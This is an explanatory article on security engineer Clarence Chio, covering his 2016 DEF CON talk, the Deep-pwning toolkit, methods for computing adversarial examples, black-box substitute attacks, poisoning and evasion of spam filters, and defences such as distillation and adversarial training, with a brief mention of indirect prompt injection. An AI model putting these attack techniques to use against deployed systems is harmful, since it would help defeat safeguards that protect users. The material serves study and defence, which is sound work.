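# Clarence Chio on machine learning in security and adversarial attacks

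## Clarence Chio's career and the terms used in his arguments

Clarence Chio is a software engineer who works on machine learning in computer security. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Security teams use it to detect spam, malicious software and fraudulent payments. In 2016 Chio gave a talk on fooling such programs at DEF CON, the yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas. He later published a book on machine learning in security and then founded two companies, Unit21 and Coverbase.

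Chio argues throughout his work that people who deploy a model where attackers can reach it should judge it by how it behaves under attack as well as by its accuracy. DeepSec, a security conference in Vienna, published an early version of this claim in 2016 in the abstract for a talk by Chio. According to the abstract, most deep learning systems (machine learning built on many-layered neural networks) were designed by people who did not have security in mind, and an attacker who understands such a system well can dupe it. The complaint is mainly about what engineers test for. A model tuned on past data can score very well on more past data, but that score is poor evidence of how the model will perform once somebody has a reason to change the data.

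Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that such attacks have worked under real-world conditions and have steadily grown in sophistication and impact.

### From Stanford to Coverbase

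Chio earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Stanford within four years, specialising in data mining and artificial intelligence, according to TROOPERS's *Clarence Chio*, a conference speaker page. Chio's first job was at Shape Security, a Silicon Valley startup whose product kept malicious bots off its customers' websites. According to InfoconDB's *Clarence Chio*, an early biography, Chio worked on the product's data analysis. It was a good place to learn that attackers change their data in response to defences, because when a defender blocks a bot, its operator rewrites it and tries again.

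Chio also founded and ran a meetup group, "Data Mining for Cyber Security", which was the largest gathering of security data scientists in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to speaker biographies of the time. On the side, he worked as a security consultant for Oracle and as a community speaker for Intel on hardware hacking and internet-connected devices.

In a 2026 interview on Third Party Threat Hunters' podcast *Beyond Questionnaires*, Chio recalls having a colleague who travelled to security conferences around the world, and discovering that organisers would pay for flights and hotels if they liked a proposed talk. Chio did some research in order to have something to propose, and now calls this the main reason for getting into security. In late 2016, DeepSec's list of Chio's talks from the previous two years included DEF CON, Code Blue in Tokyo, PHDays in Moscow, SecTor in Toronto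 and Hack in Paris. Chio's figure in the podcast is more than 200 conferences in over 50 countries, while biographies from 2018 and later mention talks and trainings in "more than a dozen" countries. Both could be true if Chio attended many more events than he spoke at.

At an early conference, Chio found a workshop where visitors learned to hack an older model of cash machine. Chio came away believing that machines people think infallible can be hacked quite easily, which fits well with Chio's later arguments.

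Chio and David Freeman wrote *Machine Learning and Security*, which O'Reilly published in February 2018. By May of that year, Chio's biography listed Shape Security as a former employer. He next co-founded Unit21, which makes software against fraud and money laundering, and was its chief technology officer. Unit21 raised $92 million, according to Shared Assessments' *Clarence Chio*. Chio has been co-founder and chief executive of Coverbase since December 2023, according to *Clarence Chio*, his profile on The Org. Coverbase sells software for managing third-party risk, which is the risk an organisation takes on through vendors and outside software it does not control.

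### Chio's part in the AI Village

Biographies of Chio and other records disagree about who founded the AI Village at DEF CON. A "village" there is an area with its own talks, contests and exhibits on a single subject, in this case the use and abuse of artificial intelligence in security. RSA Conference's *Clarence Chio*, a speaker page from a large security trade event, gives Chio the title "Founder and Co-Chair". According to AI Village's *Leadership Team* page, Sven Cattell, a data scientist with a doctorate in algebraic topology, founded the Village in 2018 and has run it ever since. The page does not list Chio among the current leaders.

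The best evidence dates from the time. In AI Village's *Opening Remarks*, recorded in August 2018, Chio welcomes the audience as "one of the co-chairs" and introduces Sven Cattell as another. Cattell then worked at the security company Endgame, which had announced a few days earlier that it was "one of the founding organizers", alongside researchers from several other organisations (Endgame, 2018). The co-chair title is therefore well supported. Calling Chio a "founder" is fair only in the sense that he was one of several founding organisers, and Cattell has the stronger claim to be called simply "founder".

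For the Village's first year, the organisers set up a non-profit in California, received about 50 talk proposals, and wrote about 50 puzzles for a capture-the-flag contest, in which players solve hacking problems for points. They believed it was the first such contest devoted to machine learning. Chio gave his own DEF CON talk in 2016, two years before the Village existed.

### Teaching at UC Berkeley

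Chio also teaches in the Master of Information and Cybersecurity programme at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Org, a profile site, he became an adjunct there in March 2019 and received a Distinguished Faculty Award for his work on the programme in 2023. The Org is the only source for both dates. The teaching is better documented, since ELC's *Clarence Chio*, a page from a network of engineering leaders, also describes a graduate course on the same topic as the book.

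One course in Berkeley's catalogue fits that description, Applied Machine Learning for Cybersecurity. Its subject suggests that this is the course Chio teaches, but UC Berkeley's *Information and Cybersecurity (CYBER)* lists an instructor called Gillick for the first terms, from summer 2019 to spring 2020, and the UC Berkeley catalogue for autumn 2022 lists no instructor.

The course runs for 14 weeks, with three hours of lectures a week. It is a broad introduction to machine learning through security applications, and it emphasizes intuition and practical examples over theory. Students need some probability and statistics, intermediate skill in Python, C or Java, and a working knowledge of Linux. The catalogue entry covers the use of machine learning but not attacks on it. According to its course description, students in Carnegie Mellon University's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023)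 build learning systems, attack them and then defend them. Berkeley's lectures may well cover more than the catalogue entry does.

In May 2018, Chio taught a two-hour workshop called "Pwning Machine Learning Systems" ("pwning" is hacker slang for taking control of something) in the AI Village programme at DEF CON's event in Beijing. Participants needed to know basic Python and be able to say in one line what machine learning is. The workshop covered attacks on a model's training data and on its inputs, with a worked example or a challenge for every concept. It was meant to prepare participants to start attacking malware detectors, intrusion detectors and the firewalls that screen requests to websites. According to the announcement, they would also gain a better "B.S. detector" for products whose sellers call them impenetrable because they use machine learning.

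### A spam filter and its scores

The terms used in these arguments are easiest to learn from a single example. Spam is a natural choice, and *Why Machine Learning and Security?*, the first chapter of Chio and Freeman's book, begins with it. Spam filtering involves an opponent from the start. Cormack (2008) points out in *Email Spam Filtering* that spam and spam filters have directly opposed purposes, since spam has to get past the filter meant to recognise it.

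A spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several categories, here "spam" or "legitimate". Flach, in *Machine Learning*, describes how a widely used filter called SpamAssassin does this. It runs a set of tests on each message. Write xᵢ = 1 if the message meets test number i and xᵢ = 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight of that test. The score of the message is then

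w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the filter marks the message as spam if the score is above a threshold, which is 5 in Flach's example.

Suppose a small filter of this type has three tests. The phrase "free prize" adds 2.5 points, a link to an unfamiliar website adds 2.0, and a subject line in capitals adds 1.5. A message with all three scores 6.0 and goes to the spam folder. A friend's message with only the unfamiliar link scores 2.0 and goes to the inbox.

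The weights come from training data, a collection of past messages that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Training searches for weights that put as many of those messages as possible on the correct side of the threshold. If "free prize" appears often in spam and rarely in legitimate mail, it gets a high weight.

Suppose 1,000 new messages then arrive, 100 of them spam. The filter flags 80 messages, of which 72 are spam and 8 are legitimate. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, 72 out of 80, or 90%. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter catches, 72 out of 100, or 72%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that it sorts correctly, which is 96.4% because it includes the 892 legitimate messages the filter didn't flag. Accuracy makes any detector of rare things look better than it is. A filter that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate here,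 with a recall of zero.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. Raising it makes the filter block fewer legitimate messages but let more spam through. Saylor University's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* explains that which error matters more depends on the harm each one causes. For personal mail, losing a job offer is usually worse than receiving an extra advertisement.

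### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the trained model as it is. The sender of the 6.0-point message rewrites the subject line in lower case, which lowers the score to 4.5, and the message gets through with its offer and link intact. Suppose the senders of 36 of the 72 spam messages that the filter used to catch find a similar trick.

| Measure | Before the senders adapt | After |
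|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| Precision | 90% | 82% |
| Recall | 72% | 36% |

Recall has halved, but accuracy has fallen by less than four points, and somebody who watched only accuracy might blame a bad week. The filter's weights have not changed. This example illustrates Chio's claim that correct measurements of a filter, like those in the first column, can still be a bad guide to how much spam it will stop once spammers respond to it.

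A poisoning attack targets the training data instead. Many mail services retrain their filters on the choices of users who press a "not spam" button. A spammer can open a few thousand accounts, send them harmless newsletters that contain the words "free prize", and press the button on every newsletter. If the next round of training cuts the weight of that phrase from 2.5 to 1.0, the original message scores 4.5 and arrives unedited. Similar spam from people who had no part in the attack also gets through.

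Attackers can also poison a model simply to make it useless. In the Carnegie Mellon course description, a spammer does this by feeding a spam filter bogus examples. If enough of them teach the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, it will filter out so much real mail that its owner switches it off. Vassilev and colleagues call making a system useless for everyone an availability violation, and causing chosen inputs to be misclassified an integrity violation. They also count evasion as an integrity violation.

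After an evasion attack, the filter's owner can find the evidence in the incoming mail and add a test or retrain on the new messages. After a poisoning attack, retraining on the same data repeats the damage, so someone has to find and remove the false examples or go back to a version of the filter from before they arrived.

### White-box and black-box access

Either attack is easier for someone who knows how the model works. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, which for the spam filter are its tests, weights and threshold. This spammer can therefore calculate the message's score before sending anything. The message is 1.0 point over the threshold, and any one of three edits would bring it under. Removing the capitals would weaken the sales pitch least.

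A black-box attacker can see only the filter's outputs. A spammer in this position opens an account with the same mail service, sends trial messages to it and checks which folder they land in. The spammer wastes some trials on a new picture or a different greeting, because the filter doesn't test for either. Eventually a version without capitals reaches the inbox, and the spammer learns that the filter tests for capitals, which the white-box attacker could read off a list. The search takes far more messages against a filter with thousands of weights, which gives the provider a chance to notice them.

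Many real cases fall in between. SpamAssassin is open source, so anyone can look up its standard weights, but not the changes a particular company has made to them. The 2016 DeepSec abstract was about an attacker "with a good understanding of the system", which is close to the white-box end. A company that keeps its model secret could reply that its attackers have no such understanding, but this would hold only if trial and error from the outside were slow or expensive.

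## The 2016 DEF CON talk on fooling deep learning systems

Chio gave "Machine Duping 101: Pwning Deep Learning Systems" at DEF CON on 4 August 2016, in an hour-long session for newcomers. According to the abstract, Chio would start with the simplest neural network, build up to more elaborate kinds, and then manipulate an image recognition system. The main claim was that a "patient" attacker who understands such a system well can dupe it. The DeepSec abstract made the same claim without requiring patience. Chio cited a paper in support of the claim in *Machine Duping* (2016), the Vienna version from later that year. That paper is about attackers who know nothing of the model's internals, so it supports a stronger claim than Chio's.

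Chio argues in his slides that models do not learn concepts as people do. A network that recognises stop signs has found weights that separate the stop signs in its training data from the other pictures, and those weights need not match anyone's idea of a stop sign. Training checks the weights only on those pictures, so the network has blind spots among the other possible inputs, where it is wrong about pictures that no person would misjudge. An attacker can search for these blind spots.

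Chio took this from the research literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, whose paper supplied one of the talk's attacks, compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only where visitors normally look. The blind spots are well documented, and the attacks work whether or not the contrast with human concepts holds. That contrast is less certain, since *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, cites evidence that examples made to fool networks also fool people who have very little time to look.

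### Three ways to compute an adversarial example

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. It turns these numbers into a raw score for each category, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Chio's slide instead divides each score by the sum of the scores and labels this "softmax". For scores of 2, 1 and 1, the slide's method gives 50%, 25% and 25%, while softmax gives 58%, 21% and 21%. The gap widens quickly as scores grow, which later mattered for one of the defences in the talk.

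Engineers train a network with a cost function, J, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They calculate how J changes with each weight (the gradient) and adjust the weights to reduce J. An attacker with white-box access can keep the weights fixed and calculate how J changes with each pixel instead. All three of the talk's methods build on this calculation.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as a search. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

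c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any answer other than l. They repeated the search with different values of c to find the smallest one that still produced the wrong label. It worked on every image they tried, and in one set of photographs the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. In a test on handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of the answers correct, while calculated changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Blind spots are therefore easy to miss in ordinary testing, even when they lie close to almost every image.

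Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the input, a list of how fast the cost rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step. Every pixel changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the cost. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This "fast gradient sign method" is crude but fast enough to run on a whole dataset.

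The third method changes a few inputs a lot. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) calculated how each pixel affects the probability of every category. Their algorithm discards any pixel that, when raised, would lower the probability of the attacker's chosen label or raise the combined probability of the others. It ranks the remaining pixels by the product of those two effects, changes the most influential ones, recalculates and repeats until the label changes. It succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the inputs on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit. This method suits spam better than slightly changing every input, because a spammer can't adjust every feature of a message but can easily rewrite a subject line.

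### How small changes add up

A model with no hidden layers shows why the gradient sign method works. Suppose a classifier multiplies 1,000 input values by weights with an average absolute value of 0.1, then adds the results to get a score s. The probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An ordinary example scores +1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

The attacker may move each input by at most ε = 0.02. Lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one changes the score by

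0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2.0

The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.38, and the classifier gives the wrong answer, although no input has changed by more than 0.02. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.06. With only 10 inputs, even the best choice of directions would move the score by just 0.02. The attack becomes stronger as the number of inputs grows, and images have thousands of inputs.

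Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. The arithmetic is exact for a linear model, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deep networks are noticeably less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The method works well on deep networks, but the reason is still disputed.

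### Attacks from outside

All three calculations need the model's weights, which a company can keep secret. An outsider can get round this through transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues fed examples made for one digit classifier to several others, and the share that still worked ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. An attacker can improve these odds by building a model that imitates the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the paper Chio cited in Vienna, described how:

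1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits, and ask the target model to label them.
2. Train a substitute model on those labels.
3. Nudge each input in the direction in which the substitute's answer changes fastest, have the target label the new versions, and retrain. Each round doubles the collection.
4. Make adversarial examples for the substitute, whose weights the attacker knows, and send them to the target.

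Papernot and colleagues tried this on three commercial services. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, after only 800 queries to each. The substitutes did not have to be good classifiers. One trained on digits drawn on a laptop trackpad got 67% of ordinary digits right, yet 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind. The target can even be a different type of model from the substitute. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which reported the Amazon and Google attacks three months before Chio's talk, identifies Amazon's model as logistic regression, a much simpler method than deep learning.

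These rates are now dated, and calling the tests "attacks on Google and Amazon" is somewhat misleading. The researchers uploaded a standard set of digits to each service, had it train a classifier, and then attacked that classifier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points this out, and its own target was Google's Cloud Vision, a finished product that Google had trained on its own data. The earlier tests also used ε = 0.3, a large change that leaves a digit readable but would be obvious in a photograph. Still, secrecy alone was a weak defence for the kind of model in those tests, because 800 queries is a small number and an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

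### Deep-pwning

With the talk, Chio released Deep-pwning, a Python program he described as "Metasploit for machine learning". Security testers use Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made attacks, to break into clients' systems with permission. Deep-pwning was meant to give developers a similar collection for attacking models, so that they could measure robustness alongside precision and recall. Its introductory README file, quoted at length in the blog post *Metasploit for Machine Learning*, describes the program as "no where close to maturity or completion" and asks others to extend it.

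Deep-pwning did not become the standard toolkit Chio hoped for. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the last code upload was in March 2023. By October 2024 the project had 558 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 133 copies that other developers had made to work on. Several lists of security tools include it, and Tsukerman (2019) covers it in *Deep-pwning*, a section of a book of practical recipes for security staff.

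The idea behind Deep-pwning outlasted the program, and researchers turned to other software. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a library that lets users run published attacks, including the gradient sign method, with simple commands. In the same month as Chio's talk, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) was already using the CleverHans version of the few-pixels attack as a baseline for their own. Newer tools go further towards what Chio had in mind. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a framework that first checks whether a defence merely interferes with attacks, runs a range of them automatically, and also covers compliance.

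### The defence that failed

Chio's slides recommended defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defender first trains an ordinary network, but divides its raw scores by a number T, the "temperature", before the softmax step. A high T makes the probabilities less extreme, so the network might give a digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on the same images, using those probabilities as the labels instead of a single answer such as "this is a 7". The probabilities serve only as labels, though Chio's slide can leave the impression that they are the second network's input. After training, the defender sets T back to 1.

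The softer labels should produce a smoother model, with smaller gradients for an attacker to follow. In the original tests, the success rate of the few-pixels attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs.

In July 2016, before the talk, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why distillation had seemed to stop attacks. A network that trains with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores roughly 100 times larger. When the defender stops dividing, softmax turns these into probabilities of almost exactly 1 and 0, and the gradients become so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The adversarial examples still exist, but the standard attack can't find them without usable gradients. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again inside the attack, made two other small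 changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected network, so distillation had added no security. In August, they published three stronger attacks, each of which succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks.

Chio may have finished the slides too early. That same July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also held against the gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues later bypassed it themselves with a substitute model, which had usable gradients because it had not been distilled. They called this type of defence "gradient masking". A developer who had tested a distilled network with the attacks available in early 2016 would have seen excellent results and been wrong to trust them. This is a problem for any toolkit of ready-made attacks, including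 Deep-pwning.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, another defence, has lasted much better. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and altered images equal weight, and continually made new altered images as the network changed. The error rate on gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

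The protection depends on the size of the changes used in training. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on changes of 0.3, their substitute attack at the same size succeeded 1.31% of the time, while a white-box attack at 0.4 succeeded 29.56% of the time.

Researchers now compare such models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its usual test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The test uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, describes AutoAttack as widely accepted. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. *Auto-ART* reports 43.21% for a baseline model from 2020 and 70.69% for a strong one that Wang and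 colleagues published in 2023. The record is somewhat higher, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Wang's model fifth. Carlini and Wagner could make an undefended CIFAR-10 network choose a randomly selected wrong label with an average maximum change of 0.013, less than half of what this test allows.

That is real progress, but it took years of work on tiny pictures, and the model still fails on more than a quarter of them. As with distillation, many defences for language models looked strong at first but failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

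### Can any motivated attacker bypass any system?

In the Deep-pwning README, Chio wrote that "any motivated attacker can bypass any machine learning system", given enough time and information, and insisted that he was not exaggerating. Although a successful attack would confirm this claim, no failed attack could count against it, because one can always reply that the attacker needed more time or information.

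A proof could refute the claim, though. If someone proves that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer, extra time won't help the attacker. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is a trivial counterexample, since it is perfectly robust, as Papernot and colleagues noted in their distillation paper. Nobody can evade a spam filter that blocks all mail, for example, but Chio obviously meant useful systems. For those, Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that proofs were much harder than attacks, and that every attempt at a proof so far had relied on approximations.

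The README sentence also sets no limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Without a limit, the claim is nearly trivial, because anyone can make a cat detector stop reporting a cat by replacing the cat with a dog.

Chio's claim can be tested once someone fixes the terms, for example by giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, a few minutes of computing per image and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. Undefended networks do very badly on these terms, and so did distilled ones. Against Wang's model, AutoAttack fails on about 70% of the images, so an attacker who needs one particular image to get through will usually fail. But an attacker who can choose among many images, as a spammer can with a million messages to send, will need only three or four tries on average. Chio's claim therefore holds up fairly well as a warning about whole systems, but badly as a statement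 about any single input.

The 70% could also still fall, because a stronger attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. This happened to distillation within a year of its reported 0.45%.

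## The 2018 book on machine learning in security, written with David Freeman

*Machine Learning and Security* is mostly about building models, unlike Chio's 2016 talk, which was about breaking them. In South Park Commons' *Protecting systems with data and algorithms*, an interview with both authors, Chio recalls that an editor asked for a book proposal in late 2016. Chio immediately thought of Freeman as a co-author. Freeman, who has a doctorate in mathematics and did research in cryptography before joining LinkedIn, led the company's work against spam and other abuse at the time. Freeman now works on online abuse at Meta. The book took 12 months from proposal to final manuscript.

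In its description of Chio and Freeman's book, the publisher asks whether machine learning can end the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders, or whether that hope is hype. Chio and Freeman answer that machine learning helps, but that no algorithm works well on every problem and attackers will attack the model too. In the interview, they advise people to be "the biggest skeptics of machine learning" even while they promote it.

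Chio and Freeman's main evidence that machine learning helps in security is spam filtering. They report that 85% of all email is spam and that the best filters block more than 99.9% of it. At those rates, fewer than one spam message would reach an inbox for every 1,000 emails sent.

### A spam filter built three ways

In *Why Machine Learning and Security?*, the opening chapter of their O'Reilly book, Chio and Freeman build a spam filter for an imaginary company in three attempts. They use 75,419 emails that the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) collected for spam research from one mail server over three months in 2007. They train each filter on 70% of the emails and test it on the other 30%.

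The first filter is a blacklist of words that occur in the training spam but not in legitimate mail. It blocks any email that contains one of these words. A single legitimate email containing the word "lottery" is enough to keep that word off the list.

The second filter relies on spammers sending many slight variations of the same message. It blocks an email whose words are similar enough to those of any known spam message. It measures this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two emails share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two emails of 30 distinct words each that share 24 have a similarity of 24/36, or 0.67, which is above the filter's threshold of 0.5. To save time, the filter compares short signatures of the emails instead of the full sets of words, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

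The third filter, naive Bayes, weighs every word instead of looking for forbidden ones:

odds of spam = (spam ÷ legitimate mail) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The first term is the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the training data, and rᵢ is how often word i occurs in spam divided by how often it occurs in legitimate mail. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, "lottery" is 20 times as frequent in spam, and "meeting" is 10 times as frequent in legitimate mail. If an email contains both words and no others that affect the odds, the odds are 1 × 20 × 1/10 = 2, or two to one that it is spam. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, although words such as "lottery" and "winner" tend to occur together.

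| Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate emails blocked | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 68.7% | 714 of 7,486 | 7,543 of 13,378 |
| Fuzzy matching | 88.6% | 136 of 7,486 | 11,038 of 13,279 |
| Naive Bayes | 95.6% | Not given | Not given |

The blacklist is worse than its accuracy suggests. The chapter puts spam at a third of the corpus, but spam makes up 64% of the emails in the results, so Chio and Freeman probably swapped the shares of spam and legitimate email. A filter that blocked every email would therefore be 64% accurate, and the blacklist beats that by less than five percentage points. Fuzzy matching improves on the blacklist by catching far more spam and wrongly blocking 1.8% of legitimate emails instead of 9.5%.

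Chio and Freeman report only the accuracy of the naive Bayes filter, so a reader can't tell how many of its roughly 1,000 errors were legitimate emails. They concede in a footnote that accuracy alone is a crude measure. They also chose its test emails at random from the whole three months, so it learned from some emails sent after the ones it was tested on, which a filter in use couldn't do. A missing pair of brackets in the printed code makes all three filters ignore the body of any email sent in several parts, such as one with an attachment, and classify it by its subject line. The scores are fine for teaching but are weak evidence of how the methods would compare in practice.

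The spammers in the corpus had never faced these filters. Chio and Freeman warn that once the company switches its filter on, spammers will notice that their emails no longer get through and will change them. They may put the text into an image, or hide a link's real destination behind a chain of redirections. Some spammers test different versions of an email against filters, much as marketers test advertisements. Chio and Freeman promise methods that reduce the manual work of keeping up, but they also tell defenders to improve their classifiers constantly, which implies that the cat-and-mouse game will not end.

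### When to look for anomalies

All three filters use supervised learning, which means they learn from emails that people have labelled. Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. It builds a description of normal behaviour that covers most of the data, say more than 95%, and flags whatever deviates from it.

Chio and Freeman recommend supervised learning when the threat is known and has recognisable features. Spam fits because spam messages resemble one another more than legitimate emails do. Anomaly detection suits network traffic better, since most traffic follows strict protocols and an intruder may do something nobody has seen before. They also describe a hospital where nurses usually open one patient's record at a time, while doctors often compare many. A fixed rule against opening many records would block a nurse with a rare but good reason, but a system that learns each role's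 habits can handle the case more flexibly.

Another reason to look for anomalies is to catch breaches sooner. According to the book's third chapter, *Anomaly Detection*, organisations take tens of days on average to detect a breach, while intruders usually do their damage within a few days. The same methods can reveal early signs of failure in a power grid or fraud among legitimate payments.

The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a company logs a million connections a day, 10 of them hostile, and its detector flags every hostile connection and only 0.1% of the normal ones. Its analysts get about 1,010 alerts a day, about 1,000 of them false. Vassilev and colleagues also note that security applications need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. Lecturers at Stanford advise engineers to prefer classification to outlier detection, keep the system's scope narrow, and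 add background information to each alert so analysts can check it faster. Anomaly detection seems the better choice mainly where labelled attacks are scarce and someone has time to review the alerts.

### Explanations, costs and production

An analyst with a thousand alerts needs to know why the system raised each one. This is a large part of Chio and Freeman's case against choosing a model by accuracy alone. In the interview with South Park Commons, they say that a company might reasonably keep fixed rules for detecting spam even if machine learning would catch more, because a rule's decision is much easier to explain. Computing power matters too, since a small device may not have enough to run an elaborate model.

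Engineers can compromise between rules and models. With naive Bayes, an engineer can list the words that pushed an email over the threshold, which is much harder with a deep network. The Stanford lecturers suggest another compromise, using machine learning to find out which features matter and then writing ordinary rules based on them.

The seventh chapter, "Production Systems", covers running a model in production. Chio and Freeman list biased datasets, inaccurate labels and missing values as data quality problems. The TREC emails are an example of a biased dataset, because a filter trained on them would reflect the mail one server received in 2007 and little of what another company receives. Labels are inaccurate when, for example, users mark a newsletter as spam because they are tired of it.

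The chapter also covers monitoring and alerting, fast responses, model versions that engineers can go back to, and "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps working in a reduced form when part of it fails. For example, a mail service might fall back on a simple blacklist if its main model crashed.

People remain part of the system through feedback. Engineers can run two models side by side on live traffic (A/B testing) and use corrections from analysts and users in the next round of training. O'Reilly's *Index* places active learning under the same heading. In active learning, the model selects the cases for a person to label that would improve it most, often those it is least certain about. This saves effort, but an attacker who can submit labels can exploit it, so the chapter includes robustness against attackers among the features of a production system.

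### Poisoning and evasion in numbers

The book's last chapter works through one poisoning attack and one evasion attack, each on a classifier with two categories. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the book.

Suppose a detector flags any value more than 3 above the mean of its training data, which consists of 100 points with a mean of 0. An input of 3.2 sets off the alarm. The attacker plants 25 points at 2, each low enough to pass as normal. After retraining, the mean is

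(100 × 0 + 25 × 2) / 125 = 0.4

so the detector now flags only values above 3.4, and 3.2 passes. The attacker can then plant 25 points at 3.3, which would have set off the alarm before, and raise the threshold to about 3.9.

The defender can limit how much any single source adds to the training data. With 5 planted points instead of 25, the threshold would rise only to about 3.1, and the detector would still flag a value of 3.2. The defender can also set aside some known attacks and test each retrained model on them before using it. If one of those attacks has a value of 3.2, the defender will notice the first round of poisoning.

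A spammer can evade the naive Bayes filter by adding innocent words. The email with "lottery" and "meeting" had odds of two to one of being spam. If the spammer adds "meeting" twice more, the odds fall to 2 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.02, or fifty to one that the email is legitimate. The defender can retrain on padded emails, as in adversarial training, or count each word only once. The spammer would then have to find several different innocent words, which is harder but still possible.

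Such defences make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Vassilev and colleagues note that modern cryptography often relies on formal proofs of security, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms.

### How the categories have grown since 2018

Poisoning and evasion were well established by the time of the book. Researchers had poisoned a system that generated signatures of computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues keep both categories but divide them more finely. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to get the desired answer. The book discusses poisoning under the heading "Model Poisoning", a term that Vassilev and colleagues reserve for attacks in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

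The larger change is in what counts as an attack. Chio and Freeman built their attack chapter around poisoning and evasion and put privacy safeguards in the production chapter. Vassilev and colleagues make privacy attacks a main category, which includes working out whether a given person's record was in the training data and extracting information about the model from its answers. They also cover attacks through suppliers of models, and inputs designed to make a model slow or expensive to run.

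About half of the taxonomy concerns generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. One of the main attacks it covers is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read. The book's contents include nothing like this, which is unsurprising for 2018. Its attack chapter is still a sound introduction to attacks on classifiers, but a reader who wants to secure a chatbot needs a newer source.

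### What real attackers do

Chio and Freeman admit in introducing the attack chapter that attacks on machine learning had "rarely been observed in the wild". They argue that designers should build safeguards anyway, because lives and national security may be at stake. That is a good argument for a hospital or a power grid, but how often such attacks happen and what they cost matter much more for a company that filters spam.

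Freeman returned to this question with five other researchers in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). They argued that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against the elaborate attacks in the research literature. The idea grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

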